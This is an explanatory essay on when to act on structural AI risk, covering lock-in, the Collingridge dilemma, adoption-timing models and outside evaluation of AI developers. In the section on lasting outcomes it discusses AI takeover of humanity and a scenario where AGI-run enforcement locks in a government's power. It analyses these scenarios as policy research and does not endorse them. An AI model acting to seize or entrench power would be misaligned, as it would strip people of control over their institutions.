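# When to Act on Structural AI Risk: Timing, Path Dependence and Leverage Points

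## Why timing matters for AI's effects on society

Structural AI risk is harm that arises from how AI changes incentives, institutions and the balance of power, rather than from one faulty or misused system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe set out the usual version of this idea in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). They objected to sorting AI dangers into accidents and misuse because both labels draw attention to the last step before the harm, when a system failed or a person abused it. Their historical example is the European railways of 1914. The trains ran as designed, but mobilisation timetables interlocked so tightly that governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one reading, which historians still dispute, this helped cause a general war.

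Zwetsloot and Dafoe identify structural causes by asking what would change if one person had behaved better. If the danger would be about the same with one more careful engineer or one fewer criminal, its cause is structural. Some apparent accidents are also partly structural. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system, but the car had detected the victim in time to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an over-sensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars, at a time when a new chief executive was considering cutting the project. Kilian's *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024) later used complex systems research to build a framework in which structural risks both arise from social structures and reshape them.

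Unlike a faulty product, structural harm often gives regulators nothing to recall and no clear date to start acting, so deciding when to act is a separate problem.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies this way of thinking to whole societies. The title refers to humans slowly losing influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them.

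Economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well at present, they argue, for two reasons. First, people deliberately influence these systems by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. Second, the systems need people to function, which is easier to overlook because nobody has ever seen them run without people. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US output, and pay for labour has taken around 60% of it for over a century, so an economy that neglected people would lose its customers and its workforce. Governments need their citizens' taxes, labour and consent. Even harmful ideologies need living believers, which has limited the damage they do.

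If AI can do most of this work better and more cheaply, firms that replace their staff will gain an advantage over firms that refuse, and governments that automate their administration will gain one over their rivals. Each replacement slightly weakens institutions' reasons for keeping people educated, prosperous and content. This can happen without anyone wanting it, even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asked. Solving one problem can also worsen another. If a state taxed AI profits and paid every citizen an income, households would stay solvent, but citizens would depend on the state instead of funding it.

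Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved into more complex ones. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete with people across nearly all thinking work, including whatever they would have moved into. Much of the argument depends on this premise, and someone who doubts it need not accept the conclusion. Even someone who accepts it may still think that property rights and elections would hold up for longer than the paper allows. Timing matters because, on this account, the process weakens votes, strikes and the leverage of taxpayers, so a society that waits for proof will have weaker tools for responding when the proof arrives. Kulveit and colleagues call the eventual loss of human influence "effectively irreversible", and concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

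### The Collingridge dilemma

The general form of this worry is much older than modern AI. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston in England, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that people can still control a technology in its early stages, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

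The Collingridge dilemma combines an information problem with a power problem. A technology's social effects are hard to predict until many people use it, but by then people and institutions have adapted to it, which makes it hard to change. Once roads, suburbs, shops and jobs depend on the car, for example, changing the car means changing them too, and everyone who has built a life around it has a reason to resist.

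*Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a study of European AI policy, is one of several recent works that apply the dilemma to AI. It suggests that the dilemma is perhaps nowhere more apparent, since the social risks of AI systems are hard to predict before firms deploy them at scale. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) concludes that the timing of regulation matters as much as its content, because market dominance, infrastructure and institutional routine can make a course very hard to reverse.

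The Collingridge dilemma rests on assumptions that can fail. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) identifies three, about time, knowledge and power, and questions all of them. The dilemma does not arise if a harm becomes apparent while few people depend on the technology. And if nobody was ever in a position to steer the technology, there was no early opportunity to miss.

Most of Collingridge's remedies accept that a technology's effects are hard to predict early on, and try to keep the technology easier to change later, rather than asking governments to regulate on guesswork. A society can keep several technical options alive, prefer many small installations to a few enormous ones, and favour decisions that are easy to correct, a quality he called corrigibility. Genus and Stirling complain that writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with these remedies. The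 remedies don't fit a simple choice between acting early and waiting, because they call for early action to make it safe to wait.

### Path dependence and lock-in

Path dependence means that earlier events or choices shape which later outcomes are likely or affordable. Railway gauge is a standard example. In the late 1820s, the engineer George Stephenson used the track width of primitive coal tramways for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway. Other British lines copied it, followed by lines in Europe and North America, and more than half of the world's railways now use it, although engineers generally think that wider tracks perform better. Every new line had a reason to match the lines it would meet. Economists call this increasing returns, meaning that a choice becomes more attractive as more people make it. Even so, Spain, Russia and India built wider railways, which still run today.

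Lock-in is a stronger notion, and people use the word in at least two senses. In everyday speech, it means that there is no way out. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on how far present events can shape the very long run, argues that this definition leaves out some of the most important cases. For example, a ruling group might be able to change the society it governs but never do so because it doesn't want to.

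The essay's preferred definition of lock-in comes from *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across the full range of mental work.) A feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before that time and much less uncertain after it. For example, informed observers might give two rival technical standards even odds of prevailing, then put the odds at 95 to 5 a year after a large buyer picks one. By this definition, most of the lock-in has already happened, even though nothing is locked in the everyday sense because anyone who wants the losing standard can still use it.

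Their definition also covers situations that keep changing. If the United States or China came to dominate the world after the arrival of superhuman AI, the winner's system of government might change many times, but the outcome of that contest could still have narrowed the range of later possibilities. The overview *what is lock in* quotes a simpler definition that Finnveden gave in an interview, in which a property is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. This is closer to ordinary permanence and would exclude a society that keeps changing within a narrowed range.

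The more flexible definition has no sharp boundary, as Forethought acknowledges, because nobody has said how much uncertainty counts as "notable". Forethought treats lock-in as a large amount of predictable path dependence. For policy, a workable compromise is to call lock-in the point after which an outcome is largely settled, either because changing it would take too much money or effort or because those able to change it will not. Lock-in is therefore partly a matter of politics. An engineer can estimate the cost of replacing a system, but that estimate is little help in predicting whether the people in charge would ever agree to replace it.

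### Three dates

People debating timing tend to confuse three dates: when a harm begins, when people recognise it, and when its cause becomes hard to undo. These often don't come in that order, and an invented example shows why.

Suppose an audit office has 20 senior staff. Each year two of them retire and two juniors join, and a junior takes eight years to become senior. In 2026 the office finds that AI can do the juniors' work and stops hiring them. Costs fall at once, and nothing goes wrong through 2033 because the juniors already in training keep qualifying. The harm begins in 2034 with the first shortfall in senior staff. The partners recognise it in 2036, when they can no longer find enough people to check the AI's output.

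The decision became hard to undo well before that. By the start of 2030 the office had missed four intakes, or eight future seniors. If it had resumed hiring that year, its senior staff would still have shrunk from 20 to 12 by the end of 2037, and the office could not have prevented this on its own. The partners could have hired from rivals, but only if the rivals had kept training people. If the office waits until 2036 to resume, its new juniors will qualify in 2044, a year after the last of the present seniors retires, and nobody will be left to teach them the work.

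By 2034, AI may be able to do the senior staff's work too, so the office would no longer need them. Early action could then have preserved a skill that was no longer needed, though whether this would be a good outcome depends on what one makes of the gradual disempowerment argument.

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) gives a reason why the market might not correct this, even though trained people would become scarce and valuable. In its economic model, novices learn unwritten know-how by working beside experts, in exchange for their labour. They have no savings to pay for training, and they cannot borrow because lenders cannot repossess skills. When machines take over beginners' tasks, that labour loses value. Output rises immediately, but later growth can fall, even if the number of entry-level jobs stays the same, because some novices end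 up learning from less able experts. If automation instead frees the best experts to supervise more novices, know-how spreads faster. Kulveit and colleagues describe a related effect, "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and individuals stop building skills because they expect machines to take them over.

It is unclear whether real employers are behaving like the audit office. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed US payroll records for between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, up to June 2026. They found no economy-wide job losses from AI. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less-exposed peers. The gap was 15% in data to July 2025. It came mainly from reduced hiring and much less from departures, as in the invented office. They present these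 findings as descriptive, not causal. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence predates generative AI.

Other studies question whether AI caused the slump in early-career hiring. The University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining* (2026) reports an analysis of 650 million hiring records that ties the falling share of early-career hires more closely to remote and hybrid work, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the payroll gap they found remains after controlling for remote work. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics, found little sign in job advertisements of a separate, AI-driven fall in demand. The payroll gap looks real, but four years after ChatGPT's release, economists with millions of records still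 disagree about whether AI is causing it. If AI is leading employers to skip rounds of early-career hiring, more cohorts are missing out while the question remains unsettled.

### December 2026 and the five positions

AI has advanced quickly during these debates. The Associated Press, in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), describes the AI of two years earlier as best known for straightforward tasks such as looking up information. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency urged immediate upgrades to cryptography standards after new disclosures by the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious bills on frontier AI (the most capable models) before the US Congress, none of them yet law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations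 and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The White House has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Nearly all of these measures examine one model at a time, which suits accidents and misuse better than harms that no single model causes.

People take five positions on when to act on those harms. Some would act early, before habits and investments become difficult to change. Others would wait and learn, because keeping options open is valuable in itself. A more pessimistic group expects no serious reform until something goes visibly wrong, and wants proposals ready for that day. A fourth group would first secure the safeguards that powerful actors could later block, and a fifth would look for points where a modest push produces a large and lasting change. Much of the disagreement is about facts.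 People disagree about how long early choices last, whether the history of social media shows that acting late fails, and whether people and firms that depend on AI end up blocking reform. They also disagree about how hard it would be to reverse what is being decided now, which covers the first standards for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps by acting through software and accounts), any legal capacity to own property or make contracts that lawmakers might give them, and the AI that organisations already use every day.

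## The case for acting early

The main argument for acting early is that a modest intervention can redirect a new technology while few people have committed to it, but would achieve almost nothing later. People who make this argument accept Collingridge's point that a new technology's effects are hard to foresee.

### Arthur's model of competing technologies

The economist W. Brian Arthur gave this argument its standard form in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). An early version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), presents the model in algebraic symbols. The numbers below are invented to make the model easier to follow.

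Two technologies, A and B, do the same job, and each improves as more people adopt it. Adopters arrive one at a time and come in two equally common types, R and S. Each adopter picks the technology that is worth more to them when they arrive and keeps it for good. Type R values A at 10 plus the number of people already using it, and B at 8 plus the number already using it. For type S, the 10 and the 8 are swapped.

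At first, R adopters choose A and S adopters choose B, so each new adopter is equally likely to move the gap between the two up or down by one. Suppose A gets three ahead, with 8 users to B's 5. The next S adopter values A at 16 and B at 15, and so chooses A against their own taste. R adopters already prefer A, so from then on everyone chooses A and its lead only grows. B would win in the same way if it got three ahead. With these numbers, the contest lasts for nine adopters on average, and each technology has an even chance of winning. Even someone who knew everybody's tastes couldn't predict the winner, because it depends on the order in which adopters happen to arrive.

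Suppose that A harms outsiders in a way that adopters ignore, and a government would prefer B to win. If A leads by L, the next S adopter thinks A is better by L minus 2, so the government must pay slightly more than that to get this person to choose B. The payment is just over 1 at a lead of 3 and just over 98 at a lead of 100. Each payment wins only one adopter, and R adopters, who keep arriving too, each cost just over L plus 2. To reopen the contest, the government has to keep paying until the lead is back down to 2.

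| A's lead | Price of the next S adopter | Price of the next R adopter | Total cost of cutting the lead to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 5 | about 3 |
| 10 | 8 | 12 | about 50 |
| 100 | 98 | 102 | about 5,000 |

The totals assume that R and S adopters arrive in equal numbers, and the totals grow roughly with the square of the lead. Acting at the very start is cheapest. If the first adopter is an R, they will choose A, and B's chance of winning will fall to one in three. A payment of just over 2 would get that person to choose B instead and raise B's chance to two in three.

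The worse technology can also win. If everyone valued A at 10 plus its number of users, and B at 8 plus twice its number of users, the first adopter would choose A, and so would everyone after them. After 100 adopters, A would be worth 110 to the next person, while B would have been worth 208 if those 100 people had chosen it.

Arthur concluded that with increasing returns, "timing becomes all-important". Timing matters little for technologies that become less attractive as they spread, such as hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive as the good dam sites run out. Two technologies can also share a market indefinitely if improvements level off. The model is simplified, since its adopters cannot wait and no company owns or prices either technology. In the 1989 version, Arthur found that adopters who try to anticipate one another's choices can make lock-in worse. The model shows how early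 choices could dominate but not how often they do, and economists still dispute the historical examples, including the QWERTY keyboard.

### Why politics may be harder to redirect than markets

Some economists think markets mostly avoid this trap. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued that if people can see that a technology will be better in the long run, investors will fund it through its weak early years, because patents and capital markets let them collect the eventual profits. The political scientist Paul Pierson replied in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) that even if this argument holds for products, nobody can patent a good institution or raise venture capital to build one.

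Pierson thought that politics is especially prone to increasing returns. Joining a new party or campaign makes sense only if many others will join, which favours groups that already exist. A worker with a bad boss can look for another job, but people who dislike a law still have to obey it, and they build careers and businesses around it. Those in office can rewrite the rules to strengthen their own position, so a small advantage can widen. Politics also has no equivalent of prices to show which policies failed, so voters and officials tend to fit new evidence to what they already believe.

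Reversing course is also harder in politics, where poorly performing institutions rarely face a competitor that could replace them. Politicians think about the next election, and most constitutions are designed to make change difficult.

Part of Pierson's evidence was Theda Skocpol's study of US voluntary associations that had at some point enrolled more than 1% of the population (or half that, for single-sex groups). Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that mark for at least five decades, and ten were still above it a century or more after their founding. This is decent evidence that successful organisations last, but we can learn little from it about the many that never grew large, and nothing about whether the survivors kept out something better.

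If Pierson is right, changing a law or a public agency is harder than Arthur's prices imply. Paying people to switch won't be enough, because someone with authority has to agree, and their authority may come from the existing arrangement.

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) give a different reason for urgency in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, arguing from research on complex systems that the case for a drastic measure may weaken as evidence accumulates. They compare AI to a pandemic, in which border closures work best before the disease has spread, when officials know least about it. By the time officials are sure, closing the border may no longer contain the disease. The comparison suits harms that spread through connected systems, such as a flaw in one widely used model that thousands of products inherit. It suits slow losses less well, because late action still brings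 part of the benefit. An audit office that resumes hiring late, for example, still gets some trained staff.

### Rules that are still taking shape

Companies and governments are now settling several arrangements that could outlast the present wave of AI adoption. One is the role of outside evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices, on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. However, Anthropic can require redactions within agreed categories of sensitive information, and it decides which material belongs in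 those categories.

In mid-November, OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The four organisations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These terms are changing quickly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an older agreement that allowed Anthropic to block the whole review, though Anthropic did not block or redact anything. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), released sixteen days later, examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR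 had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR disclosed these redactions, having secured the right to do so.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders learned of a disagreement that an ordinary company report might have left out, though they could not check much of the evidence behind it.

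Someone who favours early action would focus on the redaction clause. Giving an independent body the final word on what counts as confidential should be fairly easy while two companies and a few evaluators are still working out their terms, but would probably be harder once dozens of contracts used the current wording. An obvious opportunity is Anthropic's aim, reported by EconoTimes, to suggest by 15 December what governments might do to help such evaluators, covering who pays them, what they can see and how they stay independent.

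A month before the October terms appeared, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges wrote that METR has too few staff and close social ties to the people it assesses, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The October terms address part of this complaint, because Anthropic has given up its veto over findings, but the arrangement is still voluntary. If Gyges is right, adopting it early could even do harm by taking the place of a stronger system of inspection.

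Governments are also starting to write rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human instruction. At a UN arms conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026, they agreed to begin drafting (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026). Experts have two years to produce a text. The conference left open whether the rules will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

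The early-action argument applies fairly directly here. When an army buys these weapons, its rivals have a reason to buy them too, and its government has more to lose from a strict text. Three extra years of procurement could matter a great deal. However, the agreement to start drafting followed 13 years of discussion, so raising the issue early did not produce early rules. An intervention can require little effort, in Arthur's sense, and still not happen, because the states whose consent it needs want the technology.

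### Could some outcomes last indefinitely?

Arthur and Pierson had in mind effects that last for decades, or perhaps a century. In an August 2025 essay for Forethought on persistent path-dependence, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that advanced AI could make some outcomes last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's future.

The usual objection to acting early is that nothing anyone does now should make a predictable difference in the very distant future, because empires fall and children reject their parents' values. People who believe this often make an exception for human extinction, and some also make one for a takeover by AI. MacAskill thinks the second exception undermines their position. An AI that displaced humanity would probably build its own civilisation, so anyone who calls this bad for the long run is judging one civilisation to be worse than another. If they can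 make that judgement, it is hard to see why they couldn't also compare a future dominated by the United States with one dominated by China.

MacAskill's main reply is that past upheaval is a poor guide to the future. History could be unpredictable for a long time and still settle, as a roulette ball does. Rulers have lost control because they died, because they could not choose their successors' values, and because rebels, foreign rivals or new inventions upset their plans. He argues that AI could remove these causes of change. A dominant government could train an AGI to understand and enforce a constitution, and design its police and military robots to obey it. The government could store copies of the AGI in many places, and reload the original from time to time to check that later versions had not drifted.

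Permanent control could begin as temporary control. A world government that was secure for ten years might use that time to secure its power for the next twenty, and then use those twenty to secure forty more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity", and concludes that the point of no return may come well before anyone has the technology for permanent control. He expects the variance in the value of the long-run future (roughly, how much possible outcomes differ in value) to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover.

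The doubling argument is weakened by the fact that escape velocity requires the odds of success to improve as well as the periods of power to lengthen. If each extension of power had a 90% chance of success, ten in a row would succeed only about 35% of the time. The scenario also needs an AGI that follows its constitution faithfully, and either a single dominant power or a very stable balance between several. MacAskill thinks these developments are likely enough to matter, but he isn't confident they will come. Most proposals for early action on structural risk don't depend on him being right, because a badly designed institution that would last thirty years is already a good reason to design it carefully.

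### Early rules can entrench mistakes

The main objection to acting early is that mistakes would last too, and people make early choices when they know least. This objection is serious because the advocates' own sources support it. Arthur warned that governments may struggle to tell which technology will prove best in the long run. Pierson reports that the economist Paul Krugman had a similar doubt about subsidies for promising industries, because he thought governments cannot pick the winners in advance. MacAskill worries that once people can design the values of AI systems and of their own descendants, they might lock in the moral norms of their day and end the progress that new generations used to bring.

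Advocates can reply that a winner emerges even if nobody intervenes. In Arthur's model, the outcome then depends on the accident of who arrives first. Advocates can also favour rules that are easy to revise. Kolt and colleagues recommend this, and point out that the EU's AI Act lets officials amend some of its provisions, including the list of high-risk uses, although it is unclear what information would lead them to do so. Some early rules also have too little lasting effect, rather than too much. President Trump revoked the previous administration's October 2023 executive order on AI safety in January 2025, about fifteen months after it was signed.

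The safest early measures improve what people know without favoring one technology over another. Outside evaluation is a good candidate, because if the risks turn out to be small, the main loss is some money and staff time.

For measures that favor one option, Arthur's model offers a rough way to weigh ignorance against delay. The early payment of just over 2 raises B's chance of winning from one in three to two in three. If *p* is the probability that B is the better choice, the expected gain is (2*p* − 1)/3 of the difference in value between the two outcomes. A government that is only guessing has a *p* of one half and an expected gain of zero. At 60% confidence, the payment is worthwhile if the difference is more than about 30. A government that waits until it is certain, and by then faces a lead of 100, needs a difference of about 5,000 to justify acting.

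On these numbers, fairly weak evidence can justify acting early. But the calculation assumes that the government's worst mistake is to back the wrong technology, and a clumsy law might do more damage than that. The price also rises with the number of adopters, not with time, so waiting raises it little if adoption is slow.

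## The case for waiting to learn

People who want to wait think that a government deciding now would be guessing, and that it will know more in a few years. They don't usually claim that AI's effects on society will be harmless. Keeping a choice open until the government knows more has a value in itself, which economists call option value.

### Option value

The idea came from environmental economics. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied decisions such as whether to build on a wild valley. A developer who leaves the valley alone this year can still build next year, but nobody can restore the valley after building on it. If people expect to learn more about what the valley is worth, leaving it alone has an extra value that a comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same reasoning to companies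 in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. A firm that builds a factory now gives up the chance to see how the market develops first, so building now is worthwhile only if the firm expects the factory to do better than break even.

An example with invented numbers shows how this works for a government. Suppose there is a 50% chance that some use of AI is harmful. Complying with a rule against it would cost 60, all of it upfront and unrecoverable. If the use is harmful, the rule would prevent 50 of harm this year and 100 afterwards. A study will settle whether it is harmful by next year.

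Acting now prevents 75 of harm on average and costs 60, so it is worth 15. If the government waits, it will spend the 60 only if the harm is real, and it will still prevent the later 100. That gives it a 50% chance of gaining 40, so waiting is worth 20. Acting now is therefore better than never acting, but waiting is better still. Waiting avoids a 50% chance of wasting 60, an average saving of 30, but adds a 50% chance of suffering 50 of harm, an average loss of 25.

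Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, applied this reasoning to AI law. Rinehart argued that a regulator holds a "real option", meaning that it can act now or keep its authority in reserve until it sees where the problems are. This was a reply to the common complaint that technology moves faster than legislation. A new rule should therefore do enough good to make up for the flexibility lost by adopting it. Rinehart added that waiting would not leave AI unregulated, because more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents already bear on it, as do consumer protection law, product recalls and the courts.

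This last point is weaker for structural risk, because existing law works best when a harm has a victim and somebody to sue. For example, an audit office doesn't break consumer law when it stops hiring junior staff.

### Two kinds of irreversibility

Pindyck later pointed out that environmental policy involves two kinds of irreversibility, one that favors waiting and one that favors acting. A power station that installs filters to meet a new rule can't get its money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless, but some pollution stays in the environment for centuries.

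Small changes to the example above show both effects. If this year's harm includes permanent damage, and so amounts to 70 instead of 50, waiting costs 35 and saves 30, so the government should act now. It should also act now if repealing a mistaken rule would recover half of the compliance cost, because waiting would then save only 15.

"Waiting" can therefore describe two opposite policies. Rinehart wants lawmakers to hold back while people adopt the technology. Someone who thinks the technology will be harder to undo than the law could use the same theory to argue for delaying adoption. This is closer to the original concern of Arrow, Fisher and Henry, who were worried about construction rather than the rules against it.

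Rinehart's option may also become harder to use. If the difficulty of changing course rises as steeply as it does in Arthur's model, a regulator might learn exactly what to do but no longer be able to do it.

### If learning comes with time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled an economy in which sectors should wait to adopt a new technology. Each sector can switch from an old technology to the new one, which improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, some sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. Nobody knows whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely.

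In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming and, if one is, it takes an average of 20 years to arrive. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, that chance falls to about 13% after ten years without a disaster, 8% after 20 and 3% after 40. When a disaster strikes, half of the sectors that have switched are stuck, and the damage in each is between one and five times its output.

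A sector should switch to the new technology once the extra output outweighs the expected loss from getting stuck with it. Under this formula, if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, no sector should switch for roughly the first 18 years. Almost 30% of sectors should have switched by year 30, and all of them soon after year 40.

A faster-growing technology can justify slower adoption. If the new technology grows 1.8 percentage points faster, full adoption should take almost 60 years. One reason is that more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Another is that faster growth puts more of the technology's value far in the future, so a few years of delay lose relatively little of it. This result holds only when the damage is larger than the output. Otherwise, faster growth favours faster adoption.

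These numbers are illustrative, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain the real values are. They expect unregulated firms to adopt the technology too quickly, because firms bear only part of the damage. The sectors that do the most social harm may adopt it first. AI-generated disinformation, for example, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform.

Acemoglu and Lensman's case for patience relies on their model's assumption that society learns equally fast whether every sector uses the new technology or none does. They defend this simplification by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. They acknowledge that early adoption might speed up learning, or increase the risk.

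### If learning comes from use

Gans (2024) changed that assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* and gave quite different advice. Gans calls the learning in Acemoglu and Lensman's model "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which people discover a technology's harms only by using it.

Gans's model has two periods. In the first, a government chooses the share *x* of the economy that will use AI. Suppose that AI has a 30% chance of being harmful, and that full use brings a benefit of 1 per period but also does damage of 3 per period if AI is harmful. The government gives second-period results 0.9 times the weight of first-period results. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out by the end of the first period equals *x*, so a government that lets 40% of the economy use AI has a 40% chance of discovering the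 harm.

Suppose first that the government can reverse adoption. Full use in the first period brings an average gain of 0.1 (the benefit of 1, minus 30% of 3) and reveals for certain whether AI is harmful. There is a 70% chance that it is safe and use continues, which adds 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63, for a total of 0.73. A government that starts with no use learns nothing, so adopting in the second period is worth only 0.09. The payoff increases steadily as first-period use rises from none to full, so the government should adopt AI everywhere at once.

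A full start remains the best choice well beyond a 30% chance of harm. If *p* is the chance of harm, a full start is worth 1 − 3*p* + 0.9(1 − *p*), which stays positive until *p* reaches 49%. (The January 2024 draft has a sign error that would raise this limit to 90%.) A government with no way to learn would stop adopting at 33%. Between 33% and 49%, a government that can learn should accept an expected loss in the first period to find out whether adoption is harmful.

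Now suppose that adoption is irreversible, so the government can expand use in the second period but not reduce it. At a 30% chance of harm, the payoff is 0.1(*x* + 0.9) + 0.54*x*(1 − *x*). The first part is what adoption would be worth without learning. The second is the value of learning, which is greatest when half the economy has adopted, because with less use the government is less likely to discover the harm, and with more it has less of the economy left to protect. The best plan is to start with 59% of the economy. If no harm appears, the chance that AI is harmful falls to about 15%, and the rest of the economy should adopt. This plan is worth 0.28, compared with 0.19 for full adoption at once.

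| Chance of harm | Best first-period use if reversible | Best first-period use if irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 25% | 100% | 78% |
| 30% | 100% | 59% |
| 35% | 100% | 46% |
| 40% | 100% | 0% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% |

Irreversibility thus makes an optimistic government more cautious, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. But when the chance of harm is 35%, a government that couldn't learn would adopt nothing, while one that learns from use should start with 46% adoption, even though it can never reverse it.

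The advice would change again if people could discover the harm only through laboratory tests, which don't depend on use. With irreversible adoption and a 30% chance of harm, if the tests would catch a harmful technology more than about 19% of the time, the government should adopt nothing until it has the results.

Much therefore depends on how people discover structural harms. Gans thinks laboratory tests suit physical products but can miss what happens once people change their behaviour in response to a technology. This seems right for most structural harms, and it favours some early use. However, Gans's model also assumes that any evidence of harm will arrive before the next decision. In the audit office example, the first shortfall appeared eight years after the hiring freeze. A government that saw no shortfall for two or three years, and then allowed every office to do what this one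 did, would have been relying on very weak evidence of safety.

Gans also leaves out one of the most important structural risks, the concentration of economic and political power, because it is unclear whether any kind of learning could guide policy on it. For the harms the model does cover, Gans suggests funding several different approaches to AI, so that regulators have something to switch to if the dominant one proves harmful. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), an opinion piece, Gans accepts that AI's consequences may be hard to reverse but recommends more small experiments instead of a pause.

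### Testing on a few people first

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes a policy centered on small experiments. Economists usually recommend taxing an activity that harms outsiders by the amount of the damage. The paper shows why this may not work for AI. A developer who believes a product is harmless doesn't expect to pay a tax on damage, so the tax will do little to slow the product's release. A regulator could instead charge developers in advance, and charge the optimistic ones more. But it can't observe what developers believe, so they would pretend to be more worried than they are.

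Guerreiro and colleagues recommend a policy in two stages. If there is little uncertainty about a product's harms, the regulator lets the developer release it to everyone. If there is a lot, the regulator allows a test on a limited number of users, then approves the product or orders its withdrawal. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes. Financial regulators already do something similar. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority introduced supervised trials with limited numbers of customers in 2015, and more than 50 regulators now use them. Guerreiro and colleagues also point to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a voluntary example.

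How well this works depends on how many users a test needs. In the model, a test with enough users is guaranteed to give an answer. Testing is easy and safe if a small number is enough, but if it takes the whole population, only a full release guarantees an answer.

Many structural harms are close to that second case. If one audit office stopped hiring juniors as a trial, its costs would fall and it could still hire senior staff trained by its rivals. A shortage of senior staff would appear only if most offices stopped hiring juniors, and no trial small enough to be safe would reproduce that. Trials are more useful for harms that can occur within a small group, such as students learning less when they rely on AI.

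Guerreiro and colleagues treat an irreversible release as a single decision to allow or forbid a product, with no role for testing. This seems too strict given Gans's numbers, since people can learn even from an irreversible start whether to go further.

### Why competitors may not wait

In most of these models, one decision-maker controls the pace. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two rival firms that can each launch an AI product now, or test it for a period and launch later.

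Here is an invented case that fits their model. Each firm's product has a 55% chance of being unsafe. In each period, a firm alone in the market earns 1 if its product is safe and loses 1 if it isn't. When two firms are in the market, each earns or loses half as much. The products share some of their flaws (a correlation of 0.5). Testing reveals every flaw, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe product after one period.

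Launching untested loses money on average in the first period, so the two firms would do best if both tested first, and each would then expect to earn about 0.29. But if a firm that launches first keeps 90% of the market when a rival arrives later, each firm does better by launching at once, whatever the other does, and both end up with about 0.24. If the first firm would keep 75%, each launches only if it expects the other to, which Choi and colleagues call a race driven by fear of missing out, and if it would keep 60%, both test first.

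The race becomes more likely when the products share more of their flaws, as products built on similar models may. A firm with a safe product is then more likely to face a rival whose product is also safe, so it gains more from being first. But when tests are poor and flaws are widely shared, each firm may instead hold back, hoping the other will take the risk of finding out whether the products are safe.

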